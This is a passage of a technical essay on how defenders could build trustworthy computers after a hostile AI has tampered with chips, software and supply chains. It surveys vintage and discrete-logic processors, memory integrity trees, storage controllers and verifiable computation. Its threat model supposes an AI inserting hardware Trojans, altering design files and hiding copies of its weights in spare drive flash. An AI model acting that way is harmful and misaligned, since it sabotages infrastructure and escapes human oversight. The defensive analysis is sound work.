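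Loose chips are more plentiful. Suppose FPGA makers sell about $6 billion worth a year, distributors hold one month's supply, and a tenth of that stock by value is suitable chips at $40 each. That would be about 1.25 million chips. Fitting them with circuit boards, memory and power supplies would take at least several weeks, and longer if the board factories' computers were also under suspicion.

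Chips made before the AI existed are particularly valuable because the AI can't have altered any part of them, including the configuration engine and other fixed blocks, where random placement helps least. The date printed on a chip doesn't prove its age, since counterfeiters often relabel chips. A teaching board with a ten-year-old purchase record is more likely to be old than a reel of "old" chips from an unknown dealer. The engineer should also erase the board's storage and avoid its built-in USB programmer, which may have its own firmware.

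Old chips can often be programmed with software that is just as old. The Spartan-3E and Spartan-6, common on teaching boards, use a Xilinx program called ISE, whose last regular version came out in 2013. ISE is closed software, but no recent AI has altered an original disc from that time. *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (2026) presents an open replacement that can produce bitstreams byte-for-byte identical to ISE's. An AI system, Claude Code, wrote the replacement under the direction of the paper's author, so after an AI attack a defender might trust the old closed program more than the open one. Using both and comparing their bitstreams is safer still, because a Trojan inserted by only one of them would appear as a difference.

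## Computers built from discrete logic and vintage processors

Even an FPGA from before the AI existed contains millions of transistors in a circuit that its maker has never published. A more cautious defender could wire a processor from parts that hold only a few gates each, or use a processor so old and simple that people have already traced every transistor in it. Both options are much slower.

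### From gates to a processor

Most home-built processors use 7400-series chips, a family that Texas Instruments introduced in the 1960s. One type holds four NAND gates, and another adds two 4-bit numbers. Gigatron's *FAQ*, written by two hobbyists who sold a computer made from these chips, explains that factories still produce the basic types because engineers use them to connect larger chips.

*Ben Eater 8-bit computer project* (2021) describes a computer built in modules, following a popular online course. The registers hold the numbers in use, with one flip-flop for each bit. The program counter is a register that holds the address of the next instruction and normally goes up by one at each step.

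The adder works like addition on paper. In each column it adds two bits, A and B, and the carry C from the column to the right:

sum = A ⊕ B ⊕ C

carry out = (A and B) or (C and (A ⊕ B))

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Adding one column of bits takes nine NAND gates, so an 8-bit adder takes 72, or 18 chips with four gates each. Two 4-bit adder chips can replace those 18.

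The control logic turns each instruction into a set of on and off signals. To carry out "add the number at address 20", it sends 20 to the memory, connects the memory's output to the adder, and signals a register to store the result. The clock synchronizes the parts.

The Gigatron has close to the minimum hardware needed for a useful 8-bit computer. Its project page, *Gigatron TTL microcomputer*, describes a processor with 34 chips and 930 gates. A parts list for one copy identifies the chips.

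| Kind of chip | Number |
|---|---|
| Multiplexers, which pass on one of several inputs | 13 |
| 4-bit counters | 6 |
| 8-bit registers | 6 |
| Decoders, which turn on one of several outputs | 3 |
| Buffers, which connect a signal to shared wires or strengthen it | 3 |
| 4-bit adders | 2 |
| OR gates | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

The whole computer needs two more logic chips, for the clock and the input port, as well as a memory chip for data and another for programs.

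Some of the Gigatron's logic is visible to the naked eye. Its multiplexers combine pairs of bits as an FPGA's lookup table does, and the tables are grids of diodes on the circuit board. A diode means 1 and a gap means 0, so anyone with the circuit diagram can check what each operation does.

### What limits the clock speed

A gate takes a few nanoseconds to respond when its inputs change, so the clock must not tick again until signals have crossed the slowest chain of gates, called the critical path. *74xx Logic Families and Timing Margins* lists a typical delay of 8 ns and a maximum of 16 ns for a NAND gate in the common 74HC family. In the faster 74AC family, the delay is 4.5 to 6.5 ns.

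In a simple adder, a carry may have to travel through every column, and each column adds two gate delays. For eight bits in 74HC, the carry takes

8 columns × 2 gates × 8 ns = 128 ns

or 256 ns in the worst case. Even if the processor did nothing else in a clock cycle, it could run at about 8 MHz with typical chips and could be guaranteed only 4 MHz. Adder chips are faster because they work out several carries at once.

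The slowest path may not include the adder. *More Timing Analysis* adds up the delays in a home-built processor from the start of a cycle until the right device switches on.

| Step | Delay (ns) | Total (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps | 35 | 35 |
| A memory chip supplies the control signals | 70 | 105 |
| A decoder selects an address register | 38 | 143 |
| The register puts out its address | 25 | 168 |
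| A second decoder works out whether the address belongs to program memory, data memory or a device | 25 | 193 |
| A third decoder switches on the device | 40 | 233 |

The design switches devices on only in the last quarter of a cycle, so these 233 ns have to fit into the first three quarters. A full cycle therefore takes 233 / 0.75, or about 311 ns, which limits the clock to 3.2 MHz.

Wires add delay too, because a chip has to charge each wire and every input connected to it. In *100MHz TTL 6502* (2020), an experienced builder estimates that connecting one output to ten inputs over six inches of wire adds 2.5 ns of delay. That delay takes up a quarter of a cycle at 100 MHz, compared with a twentieth at 20 MHz. The builder's team aimed to reach 100 MHz by spreading each operation over several shorter cycles. By November 2020 it had tested the adder with promising results but had not completed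 a processor.

### Machines that people have built

Two machines are built mostly from individual transistors. Eric Schlaepfer's MOnSter 6502 is a copy of the 6502 processor on a circuit board about 7,000 times the area of the original chip. He started from the circuit that the Visual 6502 project had recovered from photographs. According to *The MOnSter 6502* (2016), he drew 61 pages of circuit diagrams, wrote a program to compare them with the original netlist, and corrected a few mistakes. He then placed 4,304 parts by hand.

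The project's website, also called *The MOnSter 6502*, gives a top speed of about 50 kHz, a twentieth of the original's. Separate transistors are much bigger than those on a chip, so each takes longer to charge and switch. The website estimates that a copy would cost $2,000 to $4,000, mostly for the thousands of tiny parts and their assembly.

James Newman's Megaprocessor fills a room. In *Vital Statistics*, Newman counts 15,300 transistors in the processor, many of which only drive its lights, and another 27,000 in its 256-byte memory. IEEE Spectrum's *The Megaprocessor Laughs at Your Puny Integrated Circuits* reports that the machine took about four years and £40,000 to build. Newman puts its speed at about 20 kHz. Elektor's *Record 10 meter wide 16 bit megacomputer from discrete parts* describes that as the absolute maximum and 8 kHz as more typical.

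Machines made from 7400-series chips are faster, smaller and cheaper. *6502 from 74HC logic* describes a processor that one student designed and built in about three months. It runs about a million instructions per second. The C74-6502, described in *C74-6502 Overview*, uses 74AC chips to reach 20 MHz. It uses the same number of clock cycles for each instruction as the original 6502, so it does the same work 400 times as fast as the MOnSter.

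*Pineapple ONE* (2021) presents a 32-bit RISC-V processor that Filip Szkandera built as a 19-year-old student. The processor can run programs from ordinary RISC-V compilers that fit in 512 kB of program memory and 512 kB of working memory.

| Machine | Main parts | Clock speed | Power | Size | Time to design and build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaprocessor | 42,300 transistors, including memory | 8 to 20 kHz | 500 W | 10 × 2 m | about 4 years |
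| MOnSter 6502 | 3,218 transistors and 1,019 resistors, plus lights | 50 kHz | 10 W | 30 × 38 cm | 6 months for the main design |
| Pineapple ONE | over 230 chips | 500 kHz | not given | stack of small boards | 2 years |
| 6502 from 74HC logic | 96 chips, including a front panel | 4 MHz | not given | six 16 × 10 cm boards | 3 months |
| Gigatron | 34 chips | 6.25 MHz | under 0.5 W | one small board | about 13 months, with software |
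| C74-6502 | about 200 chips | 20 MHz | not given | two boards | 2 years |

Pineapple ONE has nearly seven times as many chips as the Gigatron but a much slower clock, which shows how much the design matters. A commenter on the project page pointed out that a carry in the arithmetic unit has to pass through seven memory chips, which at 70 ns each takes 490 ns, a quarter of the clock cycle. Szkandera agreed that this could be one of the problems, and also suspected the wiring between the stacked boards. *Pineapple ONE*, the project's later website, describes the machine as "not 100% reliable".

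A slow computer can still be useful. According to *Homebrew CPU*, Magic-1, which has more than 200 chips and thousands of hand-wrapped wires, runs the multi-user operating system Minix 2 and has served its own web pages.

Most of the time spent building these computers went into design, so a defender who copied a finished design would need much less. An inexperienced person can solder a Gigatron kit in three or four hours, and its makers had sold 1,000 kits by May 2020. Twenty people could assemble about 40 a day if they had the circuit boards and chips. The design files are public, so any board factory could make the boards. A volunteer could then check the finished wiring against the diagram with a continuity tester.

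### Checking a small logic chip

A single transistor is easy to test on a bench. An engineer applies a voltage to one lead and checks that current flows between the other two only when it should. Someone could hide a chip in a transistor's package, but it would have to draw its power from the signals it switched. Even the MOnSter uses some chips, 164 small ones with four transistors each, because nobody still sells the required type of transistor singly.

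A logic chip gives an attacker more room. It has a power supply, a dozen or more other pins, and a sealed plastic package. One of the 28 nm chips in the electron microscope tests held about 1.5 million cells in one square millimetre, so a complete modern processor could fit in a package that the buyer expects to contain four NAND gates. The processor could behave like those gates until a certain pattern appeared on its inputs.

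A tampered logic chip could not easily detect its position in the computer. The student's 6502 has 32 identical buffer chips spread over five boards, and a buffer that carries memory addresses on one machine may drive the front panel on another. Random placement in an FPGA gives the same protection, and both fail when a part has only one use. For example, the two adder chips in a Gigatron are always in the arithmetic unit. A defender could replace them with 18 ordinary NAND chips so that an attacker could not predict where each chip would be used, but the machine would be bigger and slower.

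Opening samples is the most direct check. *Inside the Am2901* (2020) shows one person doing this with a much more complex 1970s chip, which engineers used to build processors for minicomputers and the F-16 fighter. A NAND chip needs only a few dozen transistors, so a modern processor in its place would be obvious under a light microscope. The chips usually cost well under a dollar each, so destroying 299 of them to look for tampering that affects 1% of a batch would cost at most a few hundred dollars.

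Buying chips from several suppliers makes a coordinated attack harder. The 7400 series suits this because competing companies have made interchangeable versions for decades. One of the Gigatron's designers built a copy whose logic chips came from seven manufacturers and dated from 1972 to 1989. It drew 1.2 amps and was "a bit unstable", and he had to keep a modern chip in the clock. He built another almost entirely from Soviet-designed logic chips. A defender could build two machines with chips from different makers, run them side by side and compare their outputs.

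Mixing suppliers can bring in fakes from unknown dealers. The Gigatron's makers bought only from large distributors after other kit designers warned them that some cheap batches contained factory rejects or counterfeits. But if all the large distributors use the same few factories, buying from more of them adds little protection.

The defender can also test every combination of inputs. A chip with four two-input NAND gates has eight inputs and so 256 combinations, few enough to try by hand with switches and lamps. Szkandera tested each of his circuit boards automatically, using a small hobby computer to set the inputs and compare the outputs with the predicted ones. After an AI attack, the defender would have to suspect that computer too.

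These tests are complete only if the chip has no memory. A fake with hidden flip-flops could pass all 256 combinations and then wait for a particular sequence of them. There are 256ⁿ possible sequences of n inputs. A tester that tries ten million inputs a second, overlapping the sequences so that each new input completes another one, can cover every sequence of five inputs in about 30 hours, but covering every sequence of ten would take nearly four billion years. A fake could also count clock ticks and behave correctly for a month before misbehaving.

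Testing every chip and opening samples therefore work best together. As with an FPGA, measuring a chip's power draw while its inputs are constant may also reveal a hidden circuit with its own clock.

The design affects how much of this work there is. Some builders use fewer chips by moving logic into memory or programmable parts. *Novasaur CP/M TTL Retrocomputer* describes a machine with fewer than three dozen logic chips that looks up the answers to its arithmetic in a 96 kB table. *TTL 6510 Computer*, a project completed in December 2025, uses two programmable logic chips. The student's 6502 keeps its control signals in five memory chips of a million bits each. The Gigatron's makers deliberately avoided such shortcuts, and Gigatron's *Breadboard color computer from TTL* says its logic chips typically contain no more than 10 to 20 gates each. This makes the Gigatron a better starting point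 for a defender than its speed alone would suggest.

### A warhead inspection on an Apple IIe

Arms control researchers have tried using old chips as trusted parts. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but the measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The two sides therefore need a device that takes the measurement and shows only "pass" or "fail". The country that owns the warhead must be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure it isn't rigged to pass a fake. Kütt and Glaser point out that thirty years of work had not produced a device both sides would accept, because neither could trust the electronics.

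Their earlier prototype ran Linux on an 866 MHz processor. They replaced it with an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 1 MHz 6502 processor, and gave two reasons why both sides might trust it.

An inspection device built around the 6502 is unlikely to contain a back door, partly because the processor can do very little. By one count, it has 4,237 transistors, of which 1,019 act only as resistors, and its limited processing power leaves hardly any room for a hidden program or switch. The processor's age also helps. Its designers in the 1970s could not have planned a back door for an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined, and it is implausible that a suitable flaw has gone unnoticed since then in what may be the best-understood processor in the world.

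The device first records a "template" from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, for example one that the inspector picks at random from a missile. It then measures each new warhead in the same way:

1. A sodium iodide crystal gives off a flash of light for each gamma ray that it absorbs, and a sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse. The height of the pulse depends on the gamma ray's energy.
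2. A converter measures the pulse, and the 6502 adds one to the count for that energy. There are 256 energy channels.
3. The device stops after 262,144 pulses. It finds a known peak from slightly radioactive welding rods wrapped around the crystal, and uses it to correct the energy scale.
4. The program merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison uses a chi-squared test:

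χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count. A small total means the measurement matches the template. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their tests and left the real figure for the two sides to negotiate.

At a typical rate of 2,000 pulses per second, a measurement of 262,144 pulses takes a little over two minutes. Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources instead of warheads. The "genuine" item was cobalt-60, and the "fake" was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added. They measured each 150 times, and the χ² values of the two groups did not overlap. The energy measurements were about as good as those from a modern detector system. The program took about 4,000 bytes and needed less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

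Kütt and Glaser combined the vintage electronics with two new expansion cards of their own design, one with a ready-made high-voltage module for the light sensor and the other with a 12-bit converter chip. The converter is a serious weakness because every measurement passes through it. A malicious converter could detect a signal from the warhead's owner and output the pulses of a genuine warhead, and the 6502 would then correctly process false data. Kütt and Glaser published the designs of both cards and suggested replacing the high-voltage module with separate parts.

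They also hadn't yet checked that their 6502 was genuine. They planned either to compare it with the known circuit using an X-ray microscope or to confirm its age and origin. The experiment showed that a 1970s processor is powerful enough for the job, but the argument for trusting it was still untested.

### How the two arguments apply to a hostile AI

The argument from age is stronger against a recent AI than against a government, because the governments that might cheat on a treaty today already existed in 1975, even if they couldn't foresee this use of the chip. But it applies only to chips that are actually old. Kütt and Glaser cite an estimate from Western Design Center that up to ten billion 6502s have been made, but the company still makes them, and a new one needs the same checks as any other new chip.

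The argument from limited capacity holds only if the package contains a real 6502. The package is several centimetres long and could easily hold a modern processor that imitates one. Running old software would not expose the imitation. The C74-6502 contains no 6502, yet it ran more than 75 Commodore 64 games without a problem, although many of them depend on small details of the original chip's timing. To detect an imitation, a defender would have to open samples and compare the chips under a light microscope with the Visual 6502 photographs.

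In some ways the defender's task is easier than the arms inspector's. An inspector has to convince a rival government, which may also hold the device for a time, while a defender such as a water company only has to convince itself. The company could start with a computer that has been in a local school's cupboard since 1985. An AI would need human help to swap that computer's chips.

The job itself may be harder, though. The inspection device performs one fixed calculation and could report the result with a single light, whereas a computer that accepts network messages has to handle whatever an attacker sends. The 6502 has no privilege bit to keep a faulty program from taking over the whole machine, and a trustworthy processor doesn't make up for security flaws in its software. The safest uses resemble the warhead test and need no network connection, such as reading a few sensors and switching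 a pump.

The software also has to be new, and someone may have written or translated it on a suspect computer. If the program is small, people can check it by hand. Two people could check 4,000 bytes, or roughly 2,000 instructions, against a printed listing in a few days. Kütt and Glaser were considering storing the program on punched cards, so that people could read it without relying on a memory chip. Punched cards would be even more useful against an AI, which could not alter them over a network.

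Old chips will eventually run out or wear out. Avalon Semiconductors has designed a new 6502-compatible chip that runs at up to 33 MHz and reproduces almost all of the original's undocumented instructions, and even its bugs. Once someone had inspected a chip like this, programs already checked for the old processor could move to it with few or no changes.

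## Memory, storage and other parts that resist inspection

The processor is often the easier half of a computer to check, because memory takes far more transistors. The usual on-chip kind, static RAM (SRAM), stores each bit in a loop of six transistors, so one kilobyte takes

1,024 bytes × 8 bits × 6 transistors = 49,152 transistors

This is more than ten times as many transistors as a 6502 has. In Newman's room-sized Megaprocessor, 256 bytes of memory used more transistors than the processor.

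### How much silicon memory takes

In the open SKY130 kit, the smallest memory cell has an area of 1.896 µm², according to Cirimelli-Low, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *SRAM Design with OpenRAM in SkyWater 130nm*. One megabyte has 8,388,608 bits, so its cells alone cover

8,388,608 × 1.896 µm² ≈ 15.9 mm²

A memory also needs circuits to select a row of cells and read it. Cirimelli-Low and colleagues used OpenRAM, an open program that generates memory blocks, to make an 8 KB block measuring 830.7 × 541.7 µm, or 0.45 mm². The cells fill only 28% of that area. A megabyte takes 128 of these blocks.

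| Memory | Transistors in the cells | Area of the cells alone | Area in 8 KB blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 50 million | 15.9 mm² | 57.6 mm² |
| 64 MB | 3.2 billion | 1,018 mm² | 3,686 mm² |

Basilisk, the open Linux chip, covers 34 mm², so 64 MB of memory would take as much silicon as 108 of them. At the same defect rate as before, a 200 mm wafer yields either about 715 working Basilisks or enough 1 MB memory chips to give five computers 64 MB each.

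Tighter blocks would help, but the cells are unlikely to get smaller. In *High-Density and High-Performance 6T-SRAM*, Kong, Venkatraman and colleagues announced a 1.87 µm² cell as the smallest yet on a 130 nm logic process, and the open kit's cell is almost the same size. A defender could instead build memory from flip-flops and inspect them like any other standard cells. But a SKY130 flip-flop is about 22 times as large as a memory cell, based on the sizes in OpenRAM's slides.

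Small programs can avoid the problem by running without any outside memory. Sauter and colleagues designed Basilisk's 64 KiB cache so that software can turn it into ordinary working memory, and the 4,000-byte warhead inspection program would fit in it easily.

### Commercial memory chips

Larger programs need DRAM, the kind of memory in almost every PC. It stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor and uses one transistor to control access. At 130 nm, a DRAM cell typically took about 0.14 µm², a fourteenth of the area of an SRAM cell. But the capacitors need special manufacturing steps, which the open design kits don't include. Neither open designs nor anything an old production line could make comes close to the capacity of a modern DRAM chip.

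Makers also say little about how their chips are laid out inside. *DRAMScope* (2024) tested 376 chips from three major manufacturers, using an FPGA to send them unusual sequences of commands. It inferred the arrangement of the cells from how rows copied into one another, how fast cells lost their charge, and which cells flipped when the FPGA repeatedly activated a nearby row.

Work on memory security often assumes that the chip maker is honest. *Terracotta* (2026), a design for a programmable memory controller, lists the DRAM vendor as trusted, and the vendor decides what each command does inside the chip. Trusting the vendor is reasonable when it has a reputation to protect, but less so if an AI may have altered the vendor's design files.

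Old memory partly solves the problem, if the defender can confirm its age. By the early 2000s a single DRAM chip could hold 32 MB, and discarded PCs contain plenty of these chips.

### Treating outside memory as hostile

The standard remedy is to assume that the memory chip is malicious and have the processor check all the data it reads back. A malicious chip can change a value, swap the contents of two addresses, or return an old value, which is called a replay. A pump controller that reads yesterday's water level could overflow a tank even though the number was once correct.

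Intel built a defence against all three into some of its processors from 2015. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, explains how it works. The processor handles memory in blocks of 64 bytes and encrypts each one before sending it out:

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(key, address, version)

AES is a widely used cipher. The processor picks a random key each time it starts, and the key never leaves the chip. The version is a number that changes with each write to the block, so the same data is encrypted differently each time.

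Encryption is useful even if the computer holds no secrets, because a Trojan in the memory chip can't detect a trigger in data it can't read. But encryption doesn't prevent tampering, because with this formula, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. So the processor also calculates a 56-bit tag for each block from the ciphertext, the address and the version, using a separate secret key, and stores the tag with the block. If the memory chip changes the data or moves it, the tag no longer matches.

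An attacker could replace a block, its tag and its version number with older copies, and they would still match. The processor could catch this by keeping every version number on the chip, but the version numbers for 96 MB of data take up about 12 MB. It therefore stores them in the outside memory too and protects them with an integrity tree.

In a hash tree, each entry is a hash of the entries below it, and only the top entry, the root, has to stay on the trusted chip. Intel's tree uses counters instead of hashes. Eight versions share a block, and the tag on that block depends on a counter one level up. Eight of those counters share a block in turn, and so on up the tree. The levels shrink from 12 MB to 1.5 MB, 192 KB and 24 KB, and a final top level fits in 4 KB on the processor. At 130 nm, a 4 KB block of SRAM takes up 0.28 mm², so a very small piece of inspected silicon could hold the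 root for 96 MB of untrusted memory.

Gueron illustrates a read with a smaller tree, in which four data blocks share one block of versions and a single counter on the chip is the root:

1. The processor fetches the data block, its tag, and the block of versions with its own tag.
2. It recalculates the tag on the versions, using the counter on the chip. A match means that the versions are current.
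3. It recalculates the tag on the data, using the version it has just checked.
4. If both tags match, it decrypts the data and uses it.

Suppose the memory chip returns yesterday's water level with yesterday's tag and versions. They are consistent with one another, but the on-chip counter has changed since then, so the check in step 2 fails.

Before writing new data, the processor checks the old contents as it would for a read. It then advances the block's version and the on-chip counter, encrypts the data, calculates new tags for the data and the versions, and sends everything to memory. Without the initial check, the memory chip could supply an old version number for a neighbouring block, and the processor would make it valid by calculating a new tag over it.

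When a tag doesn't match, the processor discards the data and stops using memory until someone restarts it with new keys. An attacker who guessed a tag at random would have a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of being right. Gueron calculates that even at a thousand restarts a second, a correct guess would take about two million years on average.

### What the protection costs

With the full tree, reading one block can require fetching six blocks from memory. Intel's processor keeps recently used versions and counters in a small cache, which often reduces this to two. Gueron timed a program that plays the board game Go on ten inputs. The protection slowed it by 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%.

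That is only one program, and *SecScale* (2024) finds that this kind of tree scales badly, causing large slowdowns on big memories. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains that when Intel extended the protection to servers, it removed the tree to save time and space, and accepted that the new version would not detect altered or replayed data in a hardware attack. Checking tags without a tree adds little delay. *TME-Box* (2024) measured at most 6.8 extra nanoseconds per memory access on an Intel processor that did so.

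Attackers have since exploited the weaker protection. In 2025 KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had broken Intel's and AMD's server protection with a circuit board costing less than €50. The board sits between the processor and the memory and redirects some requests to the wrong location. Intel's firmware checks for such redirections when the server starts, but the board can wait until the check is over. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), switching on the redirection while the server is running defeated the companies' earlier fixes. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that a related attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5 memory.

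These attacks require someone to open the server and install hardware, but a malicious memory chip would already be installed. A defender should therefore use the full tree. The overhead is probably acceptable, since a recovery computer with 64 MB has less memory to protect than Intel's original design covered.

Werner, Unterluggauer and colleagues (2017), in *Transparent Memory Encryption and Authentication*, published an open framework for FPGAs and custom chips that includes an authentication tree. On a Xilinx FPGA, encryption alone kept up to 94% of the available read speed, while Ascon, a cipher that also produces authentication tags, kept 54%. Sauter and colleagues describe no such protection in Basilisk, so its designers would have to add it to a new version of the chip. An FPGA owner could add it by building a new bitstream.

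### What encrypted memory still allows

A malicious memory chip can always stop the computer, either by not responding or by returning one wrong bit. Ordinary memory faults would have the same effect, so the design should correct small errors before it checks the tags. A pump or power switch also needs a safe state to return to when its controller stops.

The processor also exposes to the memory chip which addresses it uses and when. Gueron says Intel's engine doesn't hide this. A technique called oblivious RAM hides it by adding and shuffling memory accesses, but *Palermo* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2024) still describes the computing and memory overhead as significant. For a pump controller the pattern is hardly a secret, but a Trojan could recognise the pattern of an emergency routine and trigger a failure at that moment.

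The scheme also depends on its ciphers. Gueron's calculations rest on the standard but unproven assumption that nobody can tell AES output from random data. An AI might know of a weakness that people don't. The defender could encrypt everything twice with unrelated ciphers and calculate two unrelated tags, though this would be somewhat slower. The attacker would then need to break both, and to fit the attack into a memory chip that has only nanoseconds to respond.

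### Storage with a computer inside

A solid-state drive, USB stick or memory card contains a small computer called a controller. Flash memory wears out, so the controller keeps moving data around, corrects errors and records where everything is. Its firmware determines what the main computer receives when it reads a file. In 2013 Huang and Sean Cross ran their own code on the controllers of some ordinary SD cards.

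This makes old drives risky after an AI attack. A command to erase the drive goes through the same controller, which can report success without erasing anything. Drives also contain spare flash that they don't report, often about 7% of their capacity. On a 1 TB drive that is 70 GB, enough to hold the weights of a capable AI model. Encrypting new files wouldn't remove a copy hidden there, so the defender should destroy suspect drives or keep them away from any computer powerful enough to run the model.

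The remedy for new data is the same as for memory. Programs rarely change, so the trusted chip can store one hash of a program and check the program against it at every start. Data that changes needs a hash tree whose root survives when the power is off. Otherwise the drive could return an old copy of all its contents, including the tree.

*Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) gives the usual solution, sealing the root with a counter that an attacker can't turn back. This requires permanent memory on the trusted chip, and IHP (2025) still lists two kinds, one-time-programmable memory and resistive RAM, as future additions to its open design kit. Until one is available, an operator could copy the root, typically 64 hexadecimal digits, onto paper at shutdown and type it back in later.

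Integrity checks can be slow. *Hazel* (2025) tested Linux's standard tools for encrypting and authenticating a disk and found overheads of 50% to 80%, depending on the algorithms. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* reports that a careful design can reduce the overhead of the integrity checks to nearly zero.

A defender can also avoid the controller by using small flash chips with a serial connection, which leave most of the work to the main processor. Basilisk has a suitable port. The chips' design is still closed, but they are much simpler than a solid-state drive.

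### Screens, keyboards, networks and power supplies

A modern monitor has its own processor and firmware. Basilisk can drive one through VGA, an older analogue connection that sends the picture in one direction. The monitor reports its model over separate wires, which the defender can cut. After that, a malicious monitor could still show a false picture, but it couldn't send anything back through the cable.

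Basilisk's 1,024 × 768 picture takes 768 KiB even at one byte per pixel, far more than the chip's own memory can hold, so it has to be stored in the untrusted memory. A text screen with 24 lines of 80 characters needs only 1,920 bytes and fits on the chip.

A USB keyboard contains a microcontroller, which could type commands on its own. The Precursor avoids this risk by using bare switches. Basilisk's USB ports can also serve as eight ordinary pins, enough for a 16-key pad, or for a full keyboard with a few added logic chips.

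Network interfaces are the hardest of these parts to simplify. A fast one has its own processor and can often read and write the computer's main memory directly. It is better to isolate the interface on the far side of a slow serial link, as the Precursor does with its wifi chip, and have the trusted processor encrypt and authenticate every message. A station that only reports measurements can use a one-way link, with a light at one end and a light sensor at the other, so that an inspector can see that no data comes back.

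Many phone and laptop chargers contain a microcontroller that runs firmware to negotiate the voltage. A malicious supply could cut the power, lower the voltage at a critical moment to cause an error, or work out secret keys by measuring how much current the processor draws. A supply without firmware can be built from a transformer, four diodes, some capacitors and a three-legged voltage regulator. A technician can identify every part by eye and test it with a meter. This design wastes energy, but that hardly matters for a computer that draws as little power as the Gigatron.

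### Older substitutes

Some older equipment does these jobs with nothing hidden inside, although it is extremely slow.

| Older part | Replaces | Typical figures |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic core memory | working memory | 4 KB in the Apollo guidance computer, about 12 µs per access |
| Punched paper tape | program storage | 10 bytes per inch, or 10 metres for 4,000 bytes |
| Audio cassette | data storage | about 27 bytes per second at 300 bits per second |
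| Serial terminal | screen and keyboard | 960 characters per second at 9,600 bits per second |
| Teletype Model 33 | screen, keyboard and tape drive | 10 characters per second |

Core memory stores each bit in a magnetised ring threaded onto wires. The rings are visible to the naked eye, so an inspector can count them and follow the wires. The Apollo computer's 4 KB of core memory used nearly 33,000 rings, and the warhead inspection program would have filled almost all of that memory. Few workshops could make core memory today, so it would suit only very small programs.

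Paper tape is more practical because people can read the holes and a hostile program can't change them. Modern data tape is harder to inspect because its drives, like disks, contain controllers and firmware. Many serial terminals from the late 1970s onwards contain a microprocessor, while the Teletype Model 33 works almost entirely with motors, levers and switches. The Teletype would take nearly seven minutes to read a 4,000-byte program from tape, but it prints a paper record that no software can alter.

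## Using slow trusted chips to check fast untrusted ones

An integrity tree lets a small inspected chip safely use a large memory that it can't trust. Similarly, a fast chip from a suspect source can do a calculation, and a slow inspected chip can check the result. This only helps if checking takes much less work than doing the calculation, which is true of only some calculations.

Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) worked this idea out in detail in *Verifiable ASICs*. (An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip built for one job.) They call the fast chip the prover and the slow one the verifier. The prover can come from the most advanced factory available and contain any hardware Trojan. The verifier is either a chip from an older factory that the defender trusts or an ordinary processor made before Trojans became a concern. Each time the prover finishes a job, the verifier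 sends it queries about the calculation and then accepts or rejects the answer.

Proving that an answer is correct takes far more work than calculating it. When Wahby and colleagues designed their system, Zebra, the ratio was more than ten million to one in most proof systems. But newer chips are also far more efficient than old ones. The energy per operation falls roughly with the cube of the feature size, so an operation at 350 nm takes about 50³, or 125,000, times as much energy as one at 7 nm. Zebra uses a kind of proof that takes unusually little work to produce, so that the newer chip's efficiency could make up for the extra work.

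### Questioning the prover

Zebra needs the computation written as an arithmetic circuit, made up of layers of gates that each add or multiply two numbers from the previous layer. All the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime p, such as 2⁶¹ − 1, as hours do at 12.

The verifier would have to redo the job to get the correct outputs and compare them with the prover's. Instead, it can reduce a whole list of numbers to one. Suppose the correct outputs are 3 and 8. The line 3 + 5t equals 3 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1. If the prover falsely reports 3 and 9, the line becomes 3 + 6t. At a random point, say t = 10, the true line gives 53 and the false one gives 63. The two lines meet only at t = 0, so a random choice from about two billion billion values of t will almost certainly give different results. A longer list needs a polynomial with more variables, but works the same way.

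The verifier still doesn't know that 53 is the right number. It makes the prover justify the number from the layer below, and keeps going down until it reaches the inputs, which it already has:

1. The prover sends its outputs. The verifier picks a random point and calculates the value there of the polynomial for those outputs.
2. Every output is a sum or product of two numbers from the layer below. The value from step 1 should therefore equal a very long sum over pairs of gates in that layer.
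3. The two chips work through this sum one variable at a time, in a procedure called sum-check. The variable takes only the values 0 and 1 in the sum. The prover sends three numbers that define a quadratic curve F, and the verifier checks that F(0) + F(1) equals the current total. It then picks a random number r, and F(r) becomes the total for the next variable.
4. With G gates in a layer, this takes 2 log₂ G rounds. What remains is a claim about the lower layer's polynomial at two points, and one more random choice merges these into a claim about a single point.
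5. The chips repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer. The last claim is about the inputs, so the verifier calculates the value itself and compares.

A prover that starts with a wrong output has to back it up with another false claim in the next round, and so on. It escapes only if one of the verifier's random numbers happens to fall where a false curve crosses the true one. For a circuit with d layers and |y| outputs, the chance of this is less than

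ε = (⌈log₂ |y|⌉ + 5d log₂ G) / p

With 20 layers of 16,384 gates, 16,384 outputs and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a cheating prover's chance of success is 1,414 / (2.3 × 10¹⁸), or about one in 1.6 quadrillion. At 10,000 attempts a second, it would need about 5,000 years on average to succeed, and its owner would presumably stop using it after the first rejection.

The bound doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption, the prover's speed or its designer's skill. A new attack on a cipher could expose encrypted memory, but it wouldn't help a chip pass these checks with wrong outputs. The verifier needs random numbers that the prover can't predict, and the prover must commit to its outputs before it receives the first one.

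### When checking beats doing the job

| | Work grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Running the job on the trusted chip | d × G |
| Checking it on the trusted chip | d × log G, plus the number of inputs and outputs |
| Proving it on the untrusted chip | d × G × log G, and Zebra's design adds another factor of log G |

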